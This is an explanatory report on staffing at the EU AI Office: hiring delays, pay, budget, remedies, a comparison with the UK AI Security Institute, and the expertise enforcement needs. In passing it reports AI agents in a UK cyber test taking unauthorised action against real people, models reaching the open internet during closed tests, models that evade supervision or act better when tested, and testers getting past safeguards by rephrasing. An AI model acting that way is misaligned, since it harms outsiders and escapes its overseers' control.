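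The estimates also can't simply be ranked from low to high, since the 160 leaves out work that the 110 includes. Adding the Commission's 53 FTEs for AI systems to Pour Demain's 160 for models gives 213, slightly more than Voss asked for. The combined need would be somewhat lower, because the two groups could share managers, IT staff and some of the lawyers.

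## Why is hiring slow, and who pays for new posts?

The EU's yearly budget funds new posts at the AI Office, whereas under the DSA the platforms pay for their own supervision. Once a post is funded, the Commission takes months to fill it. The pay is good by most standards but far below what AI developers offer technical specialists. The roughly 40 enforcement jobs the Commission advertised in summer 2026 depended on the 2027 budget, so they had added nobody to the office when its new powers took effect.

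### From a budget line to a contract

The Commission drafts the EU budget each year, and the Council and the European Parliament must agree on the final version. According to the European Parliament's *The European Union’s budget for 2027* (2026), the Council adopted its position on the 2027 draft on 4 September 2026, and Parliament's budget committee adopted its amendments a month later. Negotiators reached a deal in November.

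Most of the new enforcement posts are for contract agents. Candidates have to register in a standing database of EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office. For the 2026 round, the European Commission also asked them to fill in a form expressing interest in the AI Office. When a job opens, recruiters search the forms for the best matches. They may invite these candidates to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview or both, but passing the test doesn't guarantee an offer.

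The successful candidate must then document their qualifications and have a medical check. Under the European Commission's (2026) notice for a legal officer in the Regulation and Compliance unit, the first contract lasts one year, including nine months of probation, and the Commission can renew it up to a total of six years.

The office will lose experienced staff because of the six-year limit. A contract agent who joined at the end of 2024 has to leave by the end of 2030 unless they find another way to stay, such as becoming a permanent official. They may have to leave in the middle of a case, since the first fine under the DSA came two years after the first investigations. The limit is also hard to reconcile with the AI Omnibus, whose recital calls for "permanent personnel".

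### Pay

In autumn 2025, Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the office's recent job notices, and EU staff also pay little tax. The legal and policy officers the European Commission sought in December 2024 could expect about €4,100 to €8,600 a month, roughly the same range over a year.

Technical staff at the top AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year, at least eight times the highest salary in that range. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's rigid pay scales make it hard to recruit from the private sector.

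Low pay is mainly a problem for technical jobs. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the salaries would be considered good in any member state and in almost any other sector. Paralegals and operations specialists don't get million-dollar offers elsewhere. Some technical people do accept the lower pay. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds that began in March and July 2024, and one member of the AI Safety unit came from Google.

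### Months of waiting

The office's first call for technology specialists closed on 27 March 2024, according to *The AI Office is hiring*, a post on EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a website about the law. The European Commission was still recruiting for these jobs in December, almost nine months later.

Risto Uuk, head of EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Uuk gave no number, but the claim is plausible, and the Office probably loses the best candidates most often because they have the most offers.

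The wait is even longer in the 2026 round. Candidates had to express their interest by 8 September 2026 for jobs that would open in 2027. Someone who applied on the last day would wait almost four months for a job that opened in January and about 15 months for one that opened in December.

The Commission recruits from an open database to give everyone equal access, and it has to check for conflicts of interest, which matter in an office that investigates a few very rich companies. These steps justify some of the delay, but they don't explain why candidates should wait nine months.

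### Citizenship and national balance

Contract agents must be citizens of an EU country. This excludes most of the American and British specialists who work at the leading developers or test their models. The Commission also accepts only diplomas that an authority in a member state has issued or recognised as equivalent, so a Dutch engineer with a doctorate from Stanford may have to get it recognised first.

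The EU's staff rules allow exceptions to the citizenship requirement, but using them can provoke political opposition. In 2023 the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist. She withdrew about a week later, after protests from the French president and members of the European Parliament. The AI Office would probably face similar protests if it hired an American to investigate American companies.

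There is less evidence that the office also has to balance nationalities. Transformer reported that pressure to do so had slowed hiring, but Baneth doubted that any formal rule existed and thought an "implicit political desire" more likely. The Commission's notice for the legal officer job fits Baneth's view. In it, the Commission encourages applications from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, but reserves no posts for them and promises to recruit on merit. Transformer gives no example of a candidate who lost a job to someone else because of nationality.

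The pool of suitable Europeans is small. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that sought-after European specialists often move to the United States for higher pay or settle in cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam. The office's jobs are in Brussels, so even a specialist who accepts the salary may have to move.

### Is the problem money or recruitment?

The team that enforces the DSA is a rough comparison for the AI Office, because it belongs to the same department and hires under the same rules. In 2025 it recruited 54 people for DG CNECT, or 4.5 a month. The AI Office's two enforcement units grew by 42 people in the 19 months to July 2026, or 2.2 a month.

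The comparison favours the DSA team somewhat, because its 54 includes everyone it recruited, while the AI Office's 42 is the number left after departures. The DSA team also needs fewer people who can test an advanced AI model. Even so, the Commission can evidently hire lawyers, analysts and case handlers faster than the AI Office has, without changing its pay or its citizenship rule. The main limit on hiring for these jobs is probably the number of posts in the budget, while for model evaluators it is more likely to be pay and the small pool of candidates.

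### The senior vacancies

The office also had trouble filling its top technical posts. Jones (2024) announced the opening for a Lead Scientific Adviser on 19 November 2024, with a deadline of 13 December. RegImpact's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* lists the job at grade AD13, with a basic salary of about €13,500 to €15,000 a month. This is well above the pay for the office's ordinary jobs, but the post was still vacant in autumn 2025. The Commission chose Alessandro Abate in 2026, and Politis reported the appointment around 1 August. The selection took 12 to 20 months from the deadline.

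The AI Safety unit had no permanent head in the autumn of 2025, at least 15 months after the office began work, though it may have had an acting head. It is unclear whether the Commission has since filled the post.

The office's two technical leadership posts were both vacant when the obligations for GPAI providers began to apply in August 2025. The office still had technical staff for its talks with companies about how to comply.

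### The 40 jobs of summer 2026

The vacancy notice confirms Soares's report that the 38 extra staff were still only a proposal when enforcement began, and contradicts McNeil's suggestion that they were already joining the office. In the notice, the European Commission estimated "approximately 40 job opportunities as contract agents over the year 2027", subject to the budget, and reserved the right to change, postpone or stop the recruitment. Applications stayed open until 8 September, so nobody hired through the notice can have started work at the beginning of August. The 38 and the 40 are almost certainly the same posts, because the Commission's estimate for the AI Omnibus puts the number of new external staff at 38.

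The Regulation and Compliance unit did recruit on a small scale that summer. Besides the legal officer job, the European Commission (2026) advertised an administrative one there, also with a deadline of 17 August. Neither was part of the round of 40.

### What the 2027 budget settled

The Digital Europe Programme, which also subsidises supercomputers, AI projects and digital skills, pays for the new posts. The financial statement for the AI Omnibus charges them to two budget lines, 02 01 30 01 for the programme's support costs and 02 04 03 for its spending on AI. Enforcement therefore competes for money with the development and use of AI, which other parts of the AI Office promote.

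The member states wanted to spend less on Digital Europe. The Council of the EU's *Council position on the draft general budget of the European Union* (2026) would have cut the programme by €55 million, more than ten times the yearly cost of the 38 posts. It also capped support lines in most policy areas, including this one, at their 2026 level. The Council aimed this cap at costs other than salaries, so it did not directly target the posts. But the Council expected "stable staffing levels" in the Commission's ordinary administrative budget, which may explain why the Commission asked for contract agents paid from programme money instead of more permanent officials.

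Parliament's budget committee voted to reverse all the Council's cuts, and the two sides agreed on a budget on 11 November. The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament had adopted the budget by 406 votes to 184, with 69 abstentions.

The Commission probably got its money for the posts. The Council of the EU's *Joint text on the general budget of the European Union* (2026) restores support lines for research programmes to the amounts in the Commission's draft. For example, one line for managing Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, is back at €89.7 million after the Council tried to cut it to €77.4 million. If the negotiators treated Digital Europe the same way, its two lines also returned to the draft amounts, but this is unconfirmed. The European Parliament's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026)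 does not list Digital Europe among the programmes that received notable increases over the draft.

Fully funding the two budget lines would not guarantee 38 new staff. The EU budget sets the number of permanent and temporary posts, but for contract agents it provides only a sum of money, and the Commission decides how many to hire with it.

The posts also depend on the EU's next long-term budget. The current one ends in 2027, so even a one-year contract starting that spring would run into the next budget period. *EU’s Digital Sovereignty Push Runs Up Against Budget Cuts for Civil Society* (Scott, 2026) reported in October that the EU wanted to agree on the 2028 to 2034 budget by the end of 2026, with the detailed legislation following in 2027. The Commission may therefore have to make its first offers before it knows how it will pay for renewals.

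### Three possible remedies

The EU could charge AI companies a fee, pay specialists more or turn the office into a separate agency. Each would remove different obstacles.

| Obstacle | Fee | Flexible pay | Separate agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few posts in the budget | Yes | No | Only with more money |
| Low pay for technical specialists | No | Partly | No |
| Slow selection | No | No | Possibly |
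| Citizenship rule | No | No | No |
| Six-year limit on contracts | No | No | Yes |

#### A fee for AI providers

The Commission expected no fee income in its estimate for the AI Omnibus. The final law lets the AI Office recover its costs from a company, but only for non-compliance involving the AI systems the office supervises. The office receives that money after an investigation, so it can't use it to hire the investigators.

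A yearly fee like the one in the DSA would be small for most of the companies concerned. Employing 110 people, the current AI Act staff plus the 38 new posts, would cost about €14 million a year at the rate for contract agents. If eight providers split this equally, each would pay about €1.7 million. That is less than 0.001% of Alphabet's turnover, but it would be a noticeable expense for Mistral AI, a much smaller French developer, so the fee would have to vary with company size.

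The DSA also shows how hard it is to design such a fee. It limits each company's payment to 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. A similar rule for AI could exempt a leading developer that makes a loss and leave profitable competitors to cover its share. Companies would probably also challenge the fee in court, as Meta and TikTok did under the DSA. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled their fee decisions because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act.

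The strongest objection to a fee may be political, because most of the companies that would pay it are American. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google in July 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, as Soares reported, and a yearly bill would invite the same complaint. A fee would also require another amendment to the AI Act. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, which was quick for an EU law.

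Still, a fee would address the main shortage better than the alternatives, because it would pay for posts without taking money from Digital Europe. It would not guarantee fast hiring. The DSA team has had fee income for years but grew more slowly than the Commission had promised.

#### More flexible pay

The Commission could offer higher salaries to the few people who are hardest to find. Doubling what it spends on 20 technical contract agents would cost about €2.5 million a year, less than the 38 new posts cost. The office still couldn't match what the top developers pay, but it might compete better with universities, smaller companies and the UK's AI Security Institute, which pays more than the British civil service usually does.

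The pay scales apply to the whole Commission, so if AI Office staff received a supplement, data scientists on the DSA team and security experts elsewhere could fairly ask for the same. A special scale would also require a change to the EU's staff rules, and governments that want to save money could use that opportunity to cut other benefits. In the meantime, the Commission could advertise more technical jobs at higher grades, as it did for the Lead Scientific Adviser. But that post took more than a year to fill, so a higher salary alone may not be enough.

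In October 2026, a group of nine outside advisers gave the Commission advice on a broader reform of its civil service. EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026) covers their recommendations on the Commission's own use of AI, including one to appoint AI officers by mid-2027. Unless these officers come from existing staff, the Commission may compete with its own AI Office for specialists.

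#### A separate agency

EU agencies can give contract agents indefinite contracts, so becoming an agency would let the office keep the people it has trained. It could also run its own selections and be based in a city where more AI specialists already live, such as Paris or Amsterdam. And it would be more separate from the Commission's trade negotiators, who may not want an American company fined during their talks.

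An agency would not solve the pay problem, because EU agencies generally use the same pay scales and the same citizenship rule. Its funding would also still depend on the budget negotiations. For 2027 the Council wanted to limit spending growth at established agencies to 2%, although it mostly spared those still being set up or given new tasks. The EU's courts also restrict how much discretion an agency may have, so the Commission might have to keep the final decision on matters such as withdrawing a model from the market.

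Setting up an agency would also take years, and some of the office's lawyers would be busy with the move during that time. The Commission proposed AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority in Frankfurt, in 2021, and it will begin supervising financial firms directly in 2028. On the same timetable, an AI agency proposed in 2027 would start its first cases in 2034.

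## What does the comparison with the UK AI Security Institute show?

The UK's AI Security Institute has about 200 staff, nearly three times as many as work on the AI Act at the AI Office. More than 100 are technical specialists, whom Britain hired for far less than the leading developers pay. The Commission could copy some of Britain's hiring methods. But the institute does research and gives advice, and has no law to enforce, so its size is a poor guide to how many people the AI Office needs.

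The institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government launched it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, building on an earlier taskforce. According to the institute's *About* page, its staff test leading AI systems before and after release, inform policymakers about emerging risks and research ways to reduce them.

### The claim of five to one

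In December 2024, Voss wrote that Britain had "five times the capacity of the EU for AI oversight". He was comparing the institute's staff, which he put at over 150, with the roughly 30 people at the AI Office who worked on the AI Act. If he had counted the whole office, about 85 people, the ratio would have been less than two.

Voss had a reason for his choice, since much of the office funded research or promoted the use of AI, while the whole institute worked on advanced AI. But he counted the institute's policy and operations staff as well as its researchers, and the term "oversight" overstates the institute's role because it can't give companies orders.

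The institute had grown to around 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. In June 2026 it put its staff at approximately 200, with over 100 in technical jobs, in an advertisement for a new director (*Director AISI*). DSIT (2026) gave the same technical figure in its annual report in July. If both totals are right, the institute lost about 50 people in ten months while its technical team grew, so the overall decline was entirely among other staff. It may also have changed how it counts people on loan or on short contracts. It has published no newer total.

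The table shows how much the ratio depends on which groups are compared.

| Date | UK staff | EU staff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Whole institute: over 150 | AI Act staff: about 30 | 5.0 |
| December 2024 | Whole institute: over 150 | Whole office: about 85 | 1.8 |
| August to autumn 2025 | Whole institute: about 250 | Whole office: more than 125 | 2.0 |
| June to July 2026 | Whole institute: about 200 | AI Safety unit: 38 | 5.3 |
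| June to July 2026 | Whole institute: about 200 | AI Act staff: 72 | 2.8 |
| June to July 2026 | Technical staff: over 100 | AI Safety unit: 38 | 2.6 |
| June to July 2026 | Whole institute: about 200 | Whole office: 145 | 1.4 |

The fairest comparison is probably between the AI Safety unit and the institute's technical staff, since both assess advanced models. The institute has 2.6 technical staff for each person in the unit. The gap in technical expertise may be wider, because some of the unit's 38 people may be lawyers, policy officers or assistants. Comparing the whole institute with the unit alone still supports the five-to-one claim in 2026.

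Voss compared the staff of the whole institute with the EU staff working on the AI Act. That ratio has fallen from 5 to 2.8. The EU has more than doubled its AI Act staff, and the institute's growth has slowed. According to the AI Security Institute's *Blog*, its technical team had more than 30 researchers in May 2024. The team then grew by about four people a month until August 2025, but by only about one a month over the next ten months, assuming that its reported size of "over 100" means just over 100. The two AI Act units grew by 2.2 people a month.

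### What the money pays for

Transformer also compared the institute's starting budget of £100 million with €46.5 million for the AI Office, using figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank. Britain's sum was about two and a half times as large at the exchange rates of the time, but the ratio doesn't mean much because the sums may cover different periods and purposes. The British government announced the £100 million in April 2023 as start-up money, not a yearly budget, for the taskforce that preceded the institute. It wanted the money to help Britain build and adopt AI models as well as make them safe. Transformer doesn't give a period or purpose for the €46.5 million.

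Yearly figures are more useful. DSIT (2025) planned £66 million for the institute in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years, "to maintain current operations". In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for testing new AI systems and developing technical standards, without stating over how many years. If the institute spends it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

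The institute's £60 million budget comes to about £300,000 per employee. The average employee probably costs less than £150,000, since nearly half of them are not technical specialists, so more than half the budget is probably left for computing power, grants and outside researchers. The institute also has priority access to Britain's public supercomputers, on which the government is spending more than £1.5 billion.

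If all 72 AI Act staff cost as much as a contract agent, their salaries come to about €9 million a year. The institute's research budget of £60 million, or about €68 million, is roughly seven times that. This ratio doesn't compare spending on the same work, because the €9 million covers only salaries and the Commission also pays for outside technical help.

Still, a tester with little money for computing can judge a model to be safer than it is. In a July 2026 study, the institute's researchers let AI agents use more computing power than usual during tests, and the agents solved harder tasks. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes their warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If the AI Office hires good evaluators but gives them small test budgets, it may have the same problem.

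### Why Britain hired faster

Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like "great startups within government". But legally the institute is no more independent than the AI Office, because it belongs to a ministry just as the office belongs to the Commission. It differs from the office in having a series of exceptions to the civil service's rules on pay, nationality and open competition.

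The AI Security Institute pays its technical staff a normal civil service salary plus a "technical talent allowance". In its *Expression of Interest*, a call for specialists in controlling AI agents, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The top level combines a base salary of £74,605 with an allowance of £70,395. Across all levels, the allowance adds roughly 60% to 100% to the base salary. In *Chief Research Officer*, the institute advertised its top scientific post at £230,000 to £240,000, while the director, an equal co-leader, would earn at most £162,500.

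The institute's technical pay range is about 60% higher at both ends than the range in the AI Office's 2025 job notices. Much of this advantage disappears after tax. At 2025/26 rates, income tax and national insurance take nearly 40% of a £145,000 salary in London, whereas EU staff pay little tax. Pay alone therefore probably doesn't explain why the institute has so many more specialists.

The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. Applicants for other jobs must meet the civil service's nationality rules. The AI Office couldn't normally hire an American, but an American leads the institute's red team, which tries to make chatbots give dangerous answers, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

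British law normally requires the civil service to fill jobs through fair and open competition, but the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, can grant exceptions. In 2024 the institute asked for help because the people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (Civil Service Commission, 2026) describes how the Commission began to approve whole classes of appointments in advance. The institute could then hire a small number of people without an open competition, as long as it kept to agreed types of role and interviewed candidates on both technical and behavioural skills. It had to report on these appointments, and the Commission allowed more once it was satisfied.

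This route is fast, but the jobs don't last long. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists the institute's head of testing as a temporary appointment for 24 months, a third of the time a contract agent can stay at the AI Office.

Britain has not solved every staffing problem either. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports frustration with rigid promotion structures and describes long security checks that keep experts new to Britain out of classified discussions. The institute was recruiting for both of its leadership posts in June 2026, and by November its careers page described Geoffrey Irving, whom it had recruited from Google DeepMind, as its former chief scientist.

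Some staff left the AI Office for the institute in 2025, but Transformer reported that Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved the other way, from the institute to the office's AI Safety unit. These moves are too few to prove that one employer is more attractive.

The British allowance would be the easiest measure for the Commission to copy, because it raises pay for technical jobs without changing the basic pay scale. But the EU would have to change its staff rules to do this, whereas the British regulator could approve exceptions under an existing law.

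### Access by agreement

The institute gets access to models because their developers agree to it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share anything. This became a problem in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute got its access back after 17 days.

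American pressure can affect the AI Office too, but the office can fine a provider that refuses access, so it doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. The institute's voluntary agreements, however, let it see models before release without the formal steps the office must take before an evaluation.

The two bodies also differ in what happens after a test, because developers are free to ignore the UK institute's recommendations. In a parliamentary answer of March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute's role was to measure what models can do and recommend ways to reduce the risks. Two months later, in an exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing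 over 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether the government should reconsider its voluntary approach. The minister replied that many of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law.

The example is a little unfair to the institute, which concentrates on threats to national security and public safety and was never meant to police image generators. But it shows why Voss's ratio can mislead, since the institute would have lacked the power to stop Grok even with three times the staff.

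The AI Office also needs people for guidance, complaints and court cases, which the institute doesn't handle. Some of the institute's researchers study questions that the AI Act doesn't require the office to answer, such as how much AI raises productivity at work, and others run grant programmes. The office may therefore need more or fewer people than the institute's 200.

### What a larger technical team can do

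The AI Security Institute's staff made it possible for the institute to compare the hacking abilities of leading open-weight and closed models in a July 2026 study. Anyone can download, run and modify open-weight models, while companies keep closed models on their own servers. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

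To measure this gap, the institute needed experts who could design realistic cyber tasks, engineers who could run them safely, and results for many models over more than a year. It tests enough models to do such work. By the spring of 2026, it had tested more than 30 advanced models, or about one a month since its launch.

The AI Office can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. If open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, the office has about that long to deal with a dangerous ability in a closed model before it appears in an open model that nobody can recall.

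The AI Office does not appear to have published a comparable evaluation. Its public output is mainly guidelines, procedural rules and the Code of Practice. This is only weak evidence that it can't do such tests, because it gained the power to demand access only in August 2026 and has good reasons to keep evidence for a possible case confidential. But outsiders can't yet judge the office's technical work by reading it, as they can with the institute's.

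Managing the risks of testing also takes staff. During one of the institute's cyber tests, AI agents with internet access took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its most dangerous cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how several of its teams then worked on tighter internet controls, live monitoring and safer test designs, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing. The AI Office, with 38 people in its AI Safety unit, would find it much harder to spare several teams for such work.

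The office can use some tools and test results that others produce. The institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, and several other national institutes already use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. They also count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France, so some of Europe's testing capacity lies outside Brussels. Published British results could help the office decide which models to examine first. It would be harder to base a fine on them, because the provider could dispute how the institute ran the test, and the office can't order a foreign government to hand over the underlying data.

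## What expertise does enforcement take, and where does the office get it?

Enforcing the AI Act takes people who can test models for several very different dangers, people who follow the AI market, and lawyers who can defend a decision in court. Cybersecurity is the AI Office's clearest technical strength. For biological and chemical risks and for manipulation, it seems to rely mainly on a panel of 60 scientists, other EU bodies, and contractors under a tender worth about €9 million. These outsiders can do much of the testing, but the office needs its own specialists to decide what to test and whether the results can support a fine.

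### Risks, markets and law

Voss called for experts on systemic risks, the market and the law without going into detail, but the tasks in the AI Act show what each kind of expertise involves.

The main systemic risks belong to different disciplines:

- For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse, the office needs scientists who can tell whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon or only repeats a textbook.
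- For cyber offence, it needs people who know how attackers break into computer systems.
- For loss of control, it needs machine-learning researchers who can check whether a model evades supervision or behaves better when it detects a test.
- For harmful manipulation, it needs psychologists and social scientists who can measure whether a model changes what people believe or do.

Few people are expert in more than one of these fields, and experts in each also need to know how developers train and release models. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at the AI developer DeepMind, told Transformer that regulators need such knowledge even to write good rules, such as computing thresholds.

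The office needs knowledge of the market, starting with which models exist. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a company that realises it is building a model with systemic risk has to tell the Commission. If it does not, the office's staff have to notice, perhaps by using the company's chip purchases to estimate how much computing power went into training. The office also needs to know who builds on each model, because an order to withdraw one could disable products in hospitals and banks. To set fines, it needs people who can read company accounts and work out whose turnover counts when the provider belongs to a larger group.

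The legal work covers investigation procedure, the provider's rights of defence, the handling of evidence, and litigation. Christoph points out that the team enforcing the DSA could draw on years of experience with EU competition law. The AI Office can also borrow procedures from competition law. But no EU court has yet ruled on a fine against a model provider, so the office's lawyers have no precedents on what proves that a model's safeguards are inadequate.

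### An invented case, from suspicion to fine

Suppose Northlake, an imaginary American developer with a yearly turnover of €2 billion, sells an advanced model in the EU. The company says its safeguards stop the model from helping with cyberattacks, but one of its engineers has seen test results that suggest otherwise.

The engineer sends the results to the AI Office through the Whistleblower Tool, a secure reporting channel that the European Commission announced when enforcement began. An operations specialist logs the report and protects the engineer's identity. A cybersecurity specialist then has to decide whether the results are alarming, since every model fails some tests.

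Before the office contacts Northlake, a market analyst and a lawyer check whether the rules apply. They need to know which company in the group is the provider, whether the model has systemic risk, and when it came onto the EU market. If that was before August 2025, the office cannot enforce the obligations until August 2027.

The rules apply, so a lawyer drafts a request for information. A model evaluator, someone who designs and runs tests of AI models, decides what to ask for. If the request only mentions "results of cyber tests", Northlake can send a one-page summary, so the evaluator asks for full records of the tests, the exact version of the model, the tools it could use and how much computing power it had. If Northlake has signed the Code of Practice, the office should already have some of this. Signatories must also use qualified outside evaluators and give the office any reports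 those evaluators send them, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Northlake replies that its safeguards block 99% of harmful requests. A statistician would ask how often an attacker can try. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts, which software can do in minutes, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The statistician would also ask whether Northlake tested clumsy requests or the kind that a skilled attacker would write.

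The office now wants to evaluate the model itself. A lawyer prepares the consultation of the AI Board, and a machine-learning engineer specifies the access. The engineer asks for one version of the model with safeguards and one without, to find out whether the model can do serious harm and whether the safeguards prevent it. Under the European Commission's procedural rules, the decision can set minimum speeds and volumes for the connection. Without these minimums, Northlake could provide access so slow that a test with thousands of attempts would take months.

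Cybersecurity testers run the evaluation in an isolated environment, which a security engineer has to build and monitor. They get past the safeguards by rephrasing their requests a few times, and the model then finds exploitable flaws in common office software. A risk analyst compares this with what attackers can already do using models that anyone can download. If Northlake's model gives attackers little extra help, the safeguards may still fall short of the law, but the infringement is less serious.

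Northlake offers to fix the problem by checking the identity of users who ask for advanced security work. The security engineer has to judge whether this would stop an attacker with a stolen account, and the market analyst estimates how many legitimate European customers would lose access. The office decides the offer is too weak, and the Commission opens proceedings.

Lawyers turn the test results into preliminary findings, with a document to support each claim. Northlake's outside lawyers and technical experts study the file and object that the office tested a version no longer on sale. They also argue that one of the outside testers was not independent, an objection the procedural rules allow a provider to raise. The evaluators answer the technical objections, while paralegals identify which passages in the file are business secrets.

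Finally, a financial analyst establishes that Northlake's turnover is €2 billion, so the maximum fine is 3% of that, or €60 million. The lawyers propose an amount that reflects how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. If Northlake goes to court, the Commission's Legal Service defends the decision. Its lawyers will need the evaluators to explain tests they ran years earlier, and some evaluators may have left by then.

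The case requires about ten kinds of specialist, although one person could fill several of these roles. If the suspicion had been about biological weapons, the same lawyers, paralegals and financial analyst could have worked on it, but the office would have needed different testers. The office can therefore share legal staff between cases much more easily than technical staff.

### What the office's own people know

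Virkkunen's answer to Müller, reported by Pisonero Hernández, is the best official description of the technical staff. Virkkunen said that most of the more than 40 people in the AI Safety unit have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". That means more than 20 people, though she didn't say how many of them are cybersecurity specialists. The unit is probably better prepared for a case like Northlake's than for any other.

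Only a few staff members are publicly known. The unit's first staff member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the think tank RAND. Transformer reported that Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. The three bring experience from research, industry and government testing, but their backgrounds aren't enough to determine what expertise the other 35 or so staff have.

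Alessandro Abate, the Lead Scientific Adviser, is Professor of Verification and Control at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes his field as the verification and control of stochastic systems, which behave partly at random. Verification means trying to prove mathematically that a system will stay within set limits, for example that a robot will never enter a forbidden area. He has also worked at Stanford, the research institute SRI International and TU Delft. His expertise is relevant to the problem of losing control of AI, although the largest AI models are far too complex for most such proofs. Besides enforcement, his job includes advising on innovation and the adoption of AI.

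The Commission has not publicly identified in-house specialists in CBRN risks or harmful manipulation. Some staff may well have the right background, and an office that investigates companies has reasons not to publish its employees' CVs. But Virkkunen didn't mention biologists when she answered a question about the EU's technical capacity, though she had every reason to if the unit had several. The office also sought outside help with both risks in 2025, so it evidently didn't consider its own knowledge sufficient.

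There is even less public information about market expertise. The recent job notices for the two AI Act units are for technologists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals, but not for economists or financial analysts. The office may be able to borrow such staff from the Commission's competition department, which regularly calculates fines from company turnover.

### The Scientific Panel

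The European Commission appointed the 60 members of the Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026, along with a separate Advisory Forum, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel held its first meeting that summer. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed. They advise on which models pose systemic risk and how to evaluate them.

The panel covers fields where the office itself has little visible expertise. Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu are biosecurity specialists, and Walter Quattrociocchi studies how misinformation spreads. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, has warned for years about losing control of AI. The European Commission says the members also have expertise in cyber offence, providers' own security and measuring computing power.

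The panel also lets the Commission avoid the citizenship rule that limits its hiring. At least 80% of the members must come from the EU or from associated countries such as Norway and Switzerland, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Ten of the 60 members are from elsewhere, including two Americans and two Britons. Nelson is Australian, and Pannu and Bengio are Canadian, so none of the three could normally become a contract agent.

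On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models. It also discussed AI systems that help build better ones, and whether people can still monitor what models do. The Commission didn't name the incidents, but a month earlier Anthropic had disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during tests that should have been closed. The panel can therefore take up a new problem within weeks, much faster than the office can hire someone.

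The panel can't replace staff because most members have full-time jobs at universities. If each member gave the office one day a month, the panel would provide 720 days of work a year, the equivalent of a little more than three full-time jobs. That is enough for good advice on several questions but not for a long evaluation, unless the Commission appoints individual members to carry one out.

The pool of experts is also small. The University of Cambridge says the panel's 60 experts include three current and two former members of one research centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, chairs the panel. In November 2026 the Commission's web page still listed Abate as a panel member, although he now works for the office the panel advises. The page may be out of date.

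### Help from other EU bodies

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, has run the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville since 2023. The centre's researchers help to enforce the DSA by studying how platforms rank and recommend content. Their experience is useful for supervising the AI systems in very large platforms, which the office now does, and probably for research on manipulation, but it is less useful for finding out whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent.

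ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has experts on software flaws and cyberattacks. In its July action plan, the European Commission asked ENISA and the JRC to set up a secure platform for testing AI by the end of 2026. Companies and public authorities could use it to find out how well a model detects intrusions or repairs faulty software. They would arrange their own access to the model and pay their own costs.

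This platform will not do the AI Office's evaluations. The Commission writes in the plan that testing AI for use in cyber defence "requires different skills and resources" from evaluating a model under the AI Act. A hospital, for example, wants to know whether a model can find security flaws in its network, while the office has to know whether the provider prevents criminals from using the same ability.

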